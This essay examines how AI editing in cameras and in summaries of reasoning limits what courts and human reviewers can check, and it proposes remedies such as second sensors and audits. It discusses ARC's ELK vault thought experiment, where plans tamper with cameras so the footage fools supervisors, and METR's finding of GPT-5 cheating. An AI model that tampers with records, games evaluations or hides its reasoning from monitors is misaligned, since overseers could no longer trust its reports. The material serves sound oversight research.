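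Generative zoom raises two problems for this draft. First, Google's AI-edit label might be enough by itself to show that AI made part of the picture, so an honest owner whose phone labels AI edits could face the higher standard while an owner whose phone doesn't label them would not. Second, the owner could meet that standard by proving that the phone took the picture, without proving anything about the plate. If the Committee revives the draft, it could avoid both problems by requiring the parties to specify which detail is in dispute.

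It faces little pressure to do so. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of 931 judges (about 1.6%) said they had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But the survey counted challenges to suspected fakes, so it doesn't measure how often a phone changed a detail in an exhibit that nobody questioned.

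### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

As people learn more about AI editing, genuine recordings become easier to deny, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Defence lawyers have begun to use a "deepfake defense" against authentic evidence, according to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*. Hany Farid warned in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) that lawyers could claim that genuine body-camera footage had been altered, and that jurors might believe them where people distrust the police.

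A lawyer trying to discredit a recording could find it more effective to argue that all phones edit what they record than to make a false claim of forgery, because the first argument is true and the makers' own advertisements support it. However, the fact that a phone processed a picture does not show that it invented a punch. Noise reduction may blur a fist, and a phone might even combine two moments, but neither is evidence that the phone added an attacker to an ordinary video.

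Judges already have ways to stop such arguments. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court set aside a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". According to Starling Lab (2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has argued since 2020 that courts have enough tools to deal with deepfakes.

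Canada has taken a similar approach without a new rule. The Canadian Judicial Council advises judges to apply existing principles, such as authentication and cross-examination (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). Judges should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. Canadian lawyers nevertheless expect more such accusations, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026).

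Under the Canada Evidence Act, a party can help establish the integrity of an electronic record by showing that the device was operating properly. But a phone that changes an R to an A as it records may be operating exactly as its maker intended, so proof that it was operating properly doesn't show whether the letter is right.

Requiring the challenger to produce some evidence is sensible in both countries, but it can be unfair when the other side has all the files. A defendant who suspects that a police officer's phone altered a picture may be unable to show it without the second version, which only the police have. Judges could order the proponent to hand over the original files and the phone's settings as soon as the challenger identifies a specific detail and a feature that could have changed it. The challenger would have to produce evidence of an error only after an expert had examined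 the files and settings. Handing them over takes little effort if the files still exist, and a lawyer who argues only that "all phones edit" would still have to make the accusation specific.

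## Arranging oversight when reviewers see model-edited data

Lawyers on both sides closely examine a recording that reaches court, but most recordings don't get that scrutiny. Staff at a hospital or security company may check thousands of recordings, or the decisions software made from them, without anyone arguing that a particular one is wrong. The usual way to make these checks more reliable is to add reviewers, but this helps less if a device has already edited the recordings, because reviewers can catch only what the recordings still show.

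### The ceiling on what reviewers can find

Suppose a security company's staff watch video clips for signs of a break-in, and every break-in leaves one telling cue, such as a bent latch. In 5% of break-ins the camera's software smooths the cue away. Each reviewer catches 90% of the cues that remain, so one reviewer finds 90% of 95%, or 85.5%, of the break-ins. For any number of reviewers working independently, the formula is:

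share found = (1 − e) × (1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)

Here e is the share of cues that editing erases, c is the share of visible cues that one reviewer catches, and n is the number of reviewers. As n grows, the second bracket approaches 1, so the total approaches 1 − e, which is 95%.

| Arrangement | Break-ins found |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, edited clips | 85.5% |
| Two reviewers, edited clips | 94.1% |
| Three reviewers, edited clips | 94.9% |
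| Any number of reviewers, edited clips | Never more than 95% |
| One reviewer with edited clips, one with unedited clips | 98.6% |
| Two reviewers, unedited clips | 99% |

A third reviewer adds less than one percentage point. Giving the second reviewer the unedited clips adds four and a half, without hiring anyone.

The figures for several reviewers are optimistic, because two people watching the same murky clip will often miss the same latch. An average of 5% can also hide a much lower ceiling for some kinds of cue. If the software mostly erases small cues, reviewers may find nearly all the smashed doors but hardly any of the bent latches.

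Adding reviewers does not protect against detail the software invents. If the software turns a shadow into a crowbar, everyone who watches the clip sees a crowbar, and their agreement makes the error look better supported than it is.

### When one model both edits and decides

The ceiling matters more when the reviewer is checking a decision by the same model that edited the record. For example, a warehouse vehicle's software might clean up the camera image and also decide whether the path is clear, and a supervisor might later check those decisions against the saved video.

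Suppose the vehicle makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the editing erases the cue that would reveal a mistake in 500 cases. If the editing and the decisions come from two unrelated programs, about five of the 100 wrong decisions will fall among those 500 cases. The supervisor could in principle catch the other 95.

If the same model edits the recording and makes the decision, a single gap in its training can cause errors in both. A model that has rarely seen a grey strap on a grey floor may smooth the strap away and also judge the path to be clear. If 60 of the 100 wrong decisions had an erased cue, the supervisor could catch at most 40, even though the editing still erased cues in only 5% of all cases.

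A buyer should therefore ask how often the cue survives when the decision was wrong. The maker's overall rate of editing errors does not measure this. The supervisor's statistics will not show the problem either, because in those 60 cases the video appears to confirm the decision. If the company then trains the model on the supervisor's verdicts, the model will learn to treat all 60 decisions as right.

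### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, studied a more extreme version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report it announced in 2021 in *ARC's first technical report*. In the report's thought experiment, an AI system controls a vault full of sensors and machinery, built to protect a diamond.

*Core assumptions of ELK* quotes the main passages. Engineers train one model, the predictor, to forecast what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A planning program then searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with a camera and produce footage that looks just as good.

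ARC wants to train a further program, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault using the predictor's internal workings. The difficulty is that two very different reporters can give the same answers in ordinary cases. One gives the true answer, and the other gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares them on the question of whether the diamond is still on its pedestal:

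| What happened | What the camera shows | True answer | Answer a viewer would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacked the camera and took it | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the second case separates the two reporters, and people who see nothing but the footage cannot label such cases correctly for training.

In another of ARC's examples, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. On the first attempt the screen takes a second to go up, on the next half a second, and so on. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, but a viewer would detect only the ninth.

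ARC invited solutions, received 197 and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, but it also described counterexamples to the main families of proposals. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera, which is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, and then testing whether that reason still holds in a new case. One can likewise ask whether a letter in a photograph of a number plate came out as an A because of light from the plate or because of something else. The method needs a definition of an explanation, and ARC admitted that it did not yet have an adequate one.

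With both the vault and the phone, a sensor's output can look right but misrepresent the scene. In the vault, the tampering comes from the search over plans, which favours any trick that improves the footage. ARC does not assume that the predictor tries to mislead anyone. A phone camera instead fills a blurred area with whatever its training pictures make likely. Its errors are not selected to fall where reviewers fail to look, so tests on known scenes can help a great deal in predicting them.

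The remedies also differ. ARC assumes that any combination of sensors can be fooled, whereas a second camera will usually expose a letter that a phone has invented. ARC also assumes that the predictor contains the truth about the diamond somewhere, and the task is to extract it. If the phone's sensor recorded a number plate only as a smear, the phone contains no true answer to extract.

The analogy has some merit even on strategy. Manufacturers tune their cameras towards pictures that customers like, which weakly selects for records that look good. But this selection happens in the factory, and the phone does not adapt to the person who will later examine a particular photo.

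### Summaries of an AI system's reasoning

AI developers edit a different kind of record, the chain of thought, in which a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. If an AI agent deletes the wrong file, a supervisor might read the chain of thought to find out why. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now offer ordinary customers a summary instead of the full text.

Anthropic moved to summarised reasoning in stages. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, in 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while the newer Claude 4 models returned summaries. Few customers would have noticed at first, because most of Claude 4's reasoning was still shown in full. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes Anthropic as saying that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to be summarised.

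The current documentation, Anthropic's *Thinking*, is stricter. No setting returns the raw text of the reasoning, and a different model writes the summary. On Claude 5 and later models, customers get the summary only if they request it. Anthropic says that summarising prevents misuse and preserves the key ideas, but customers cannot check the second claim.

OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and returns a summary only on request. It removes stored reasoning when a customer switches to another family of models, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation (training one model on another's output). Google describes its thought summaries in *Gemini thinking* as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts and warns that a summary may be empty.

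The ceiling also applies to summaries of a model's reasoning. If the summary omits the telling sentence in 5% of cases, reviewers who read only summaries will miss those cases, however many reviewers there are. But a summary is less deceptive than an edited photo, because its readers know that something is missing. They can estimate how much, since Anthropic and OpenAI report or bill for the full length of the reasoning.

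Anthropic also returns the full text in encrypted form with each response, so that the model can continue a conversation. The customer therefore holds the original, a little like the negative that Apple's sensor signs, but has no way to read it.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay published in June 2025, argues for wider access on the grounds that the choice to show only a sanitised summary determines whether the people who depend on a system, and outside auditors, can understand it.

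Some auditors do get the full text. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning had detected many cases of cheating. For a later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. An auditor with this access could run the same review on the raw text and on the summaries. The difference in the number of problems found would be a direct estimate of how many the summaries hide.

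Even the raw text is not raw data in the way a sensor reading is. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that visible reasoning can be incomplete, or a justification made up afterwards. It also warns that a monitor can fail even when the reasoning is faithful, if the task is too hard for the monitor to judge. In the formula above, access to the raw text reduces e, the share of cues erased, but does not raise c, the share of visible cues that the reviewer catches.

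### What edited pictures do to the people who view them

Even experienced reviewers may not notice when a picture has been altered. In the experiment with photographs of television screens, the students did no better than guessing even though they knew what to look for. The experiment tested only whether people can recognise a photographed screen. Spotting one changed detail in an ordinary photo is probably harder than that when the false detail is as plausible as the true one.

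Edited pictures can also change what a witness remembers. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people in the United States viewed 24 unedited pictures over two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each of four groups of 50 then saw a different second set of pictures.

One group saw the same pictures again. A second group saw them after the researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, made from either the unedited or the edited pictures. Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures, each with the crucial detail masked.

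| What the group saw second | False answers about the originals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited pictures | 18.9% | 66.2% |
| Videos made from unedited pictures | 23.7% | 58.2% |
| AI-edited pictures | 31.4% | 53.9% |
| Videos made from AI-edited pictures | 38.7% | 43.8% |

The remaining answers were "unsure", and their share did not differ significantly between the groups. This matters to an interviewer because the edited pictures mostly turned correct answers into wrong ones without making participants noticeably more hesitant. Those who saw videos of edited pictures were 1.19 times as confident in their false memories as the control group.

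The second set carried an "AI-enhanced" label, and the participants knew they would see filtered versions. A general label therefore did not prevent the effect. The experiment cannot show whether the label reduced the effect, because all four groups saw a label.

The set-up also made false memories more likely. People saw each picture for about five seconds, and the scenes meant nothing to them. The researchers chose edits that changed a picture's meaning, whereas most capture-time editing only sharpens a texture. Someone who was in a car accident will remember it better than a stranger's wedding photo, but they may look at their own picture of the accident dozens of times before anyone interviews them as a witness.

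An investigator should therefore take the witness's account before showing them the photograph. Once the witness has studied an edited picture, their agreement with it is no longer an independent check. A second reviewer's agreement is not independent either if they have already seen the first reviewer's enhanced copy.

Viewers can also use false detail to reject a genuine recording. The US House Oversight Committee released a video deposition in which Ghislaine Maxwell, Jeffrey Epstein's long-time associate, appeared remotely from prison. NDTV reports that some social media users claimed the woman on screen was a body double. Part of their evidence was a still that somebody had enlarged with AI, according to anlen and Cizek in *AI Enhancement Isn't Assistance—It's Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*. The users compared the face in the still with other photographs of Maxwell and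 found differences in its structure.

Hany Farid said the differences probably came from both invented detail and optical distortion, since a face looks different depending on the lens and the distance. There is no credible evidence that the woman was anyone other than Maxwell. The users had compared real photographs of her with features that the software had partly made up. Asking more people to compare the same still would not have corrected this, and the low-quality video may not have contained enough detail for a reliable comparison.

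In another case that anlen and Cizek describe, someone used AI to make a sharp still from blurry bystander footage of a shooting in Minneapolis. The image led some viewers to believe that Alex Pretti was holding a gun, when he was holding a phone. In both cases the editing happened after capture, so the earlier footage still existed and others could use it to correct the error.

### A second sensor, or the unedited data on request

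The most reliable way to raise the ceiling is to add a second sensor whose data does not pass through the same model. If each sensor loses the cue in 5% of cases, independently of the other, both lose it in only 0.25%, and the ceiling rises from 95% to 99.75%. If both feeds go through the same software, they may well lose the same cues, and the ceiling could stay at 95%.

Adding a different type of sensor is safer than adding another camera. In one of ARC's simplified versions of the vault, a pressure plate weighs whatever is on the pedestal while two cameras record its colour. A warehouse could pair its cameras with a distance sensor. Hospitals similarly check a fast scan against a fuller one.

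A second sensor adds work as well as equipment costs. Staff have to keep the two records aligned in time and investigate when they disagree, including when the second sensor is at fault. An organisation can limit this work by sending only the disagreements to a reviewer. It should also keep the second sensor's data out of the first model's training, so that the two records do not come to share the same errors.

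Keeping the unedited data and releasing it on request takes fewer resources, but reviewers usually ask for it only when something looks odd, and nothing may look odd once an edit has erased the cue. In the break-in example, a single reviewer who asked only when something looked odd would still find no more than 85.5%.

If the reviewer looked at the unedited version of one in ten clips, chosen at random, the share of break-ins found would rise only from 85.5% to about 86%. Random checks are much better at revealing that a system has a problem than at catching individual cases, so the reviewer needs the unedited data for every decision that could cause serious harm.

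### Marks on inferred regions

If the device marks the pixels that a model may have invented, as Punnappurath and colleagues propose, reviewers can better target their requests for unedited data. Starling Lab's *The Post-Photographic Age Is Here. What Does That Mean for Trust?* (2026) describes why looking at the image is not enough to find invented content. The lab, a joint project of Stanford University and the University of Southern California, used an AI tool to turn a 1940s photograph of the forced detention of Japanese Americans into a three-dimensional scene. The model added buildings, landscape and objects that the photographer had not captured, and every surface looked equally real to someone moving through the scene.

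Starling Lab is researching overlays that use colour or blur to show where the captured part ends. It has not published test results, so nobody can yet say how much these overlays improve a reviewer's judgement.

If the camera flagged four out of five erased cues, and the reviewer opened the unedited version of every flagged clip, only 1% of cues would remain hidden from the reviewer and the ceiling would rise to 99%. The benefit depends on how many harmless areas the camera also flags. If it flags half of every night-time clip, reviewers will either spend their time on unnecessary comparisons or learn to ignore the flags.

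The mark on edited data has to cover removals as well as additions, so that a reviewer who sees a marked patch of bare floor knows to ask what was there before.

### Random audits

An audit compares a random sample of edited records with their unedited versions. If a proportion p of the records is faulty, the chance that n checks find no fault is:

chance of missing the problem = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a fault rate of 1%, the chance that 300 checks find no faults is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is also why a hospital needs about 300 patients to test a reconstruction tool for false lesions. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is three divided by the fault rate, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks.

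The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every fault. If the auditor catches only 90% of them, 300 clean checks leave a 6.6% chance of missing the problem, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 332 checks.

Rare events are a bigger problem. Suppose only 2% of clips contain a break-in, and the software erases the cue in 5% of those. A harmful erasure then occurs in one clip in 1,000, and an audit of 300 random clips has a 74% chance of finding none. The company would do better to audit 300 clips of break-ins confirmed by another source, such as the owner's later report. If it has too few, it can stage some break-ins.

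At five minutes each, 300 comparisons take 25 hours. The result may also be out of date after the next software update, which can change how the device edits. An organisation that cannot repeat the audit after every update could delay updates until it has tested them, but this would also delay security fixes. Someone other than the supplier should draw the sample, after the device has saved the recordings.

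### Limits on editing, and the case for it

In safety-critical work, an organisation can also restrict what the device may do. A sensible rule would let the device correct known distortions and merge real frames, but forbid a model to fill in or replace content in the copy of record. Eric Yang, who runs the company behind the enhancement program excluded in *Puloka*, told anlen and Cizek that such software synthesises detail rather than finding it, and cautioned against relying on it for forensic material.

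A narrower rule could ban generative filling in only for certain subjects, such as faces. Anlen and Cizek point out that inventing foliage is unlikely to matter much, while reconstructing a face matters far more. But this rule would share the weakness of Google's exclusion of people from its generative zoom, because the device has to recognise a face before it can leave it alone. A ban on all generative filling in is cruder but easier to check. It may also mean buying special equipment, since many ordinary cameras do not let the owner switch everything off.

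The strongest reason not to ban editing altogether is that people can miss a great deal in unedited data. Suppose the security company's night clips are so noisy that a reviewer catches only 70% of the cues in them. The edited clips, with 5% of cues erased and 90% of the rest caught, give 85.5%. A company that insisted on unedited clips would then miss about twice as many break-ins. Editing is worthwhile for a lone reviewer whenever the gain in visibility outweighs the loss:

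(1 − e) × c with editing > c without editing

Summaries of reasoning can be defended in a similar way. According to OpenAI, a model may generate tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, or fragments of words, for one problem. Few supervisors could read that much text for every decision, and a good summary may direct them to the right passage. Starling Lab similarly argues that three-dimensional reconstructions can help jurors understand where people stood at a crime scene, as long as the source images are authentic and the process is open.

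An organisation that has kept both versions can give the edited clips to one reviewer and the unedited clips to another. In the night-time example, the two would together find about 96% if they worked independently. The first can see more, and the second can find some of what the software removed. They should each write down their conclusions before comparing them, so that the sharper picture does not change what the second reviewer thinks they saw.
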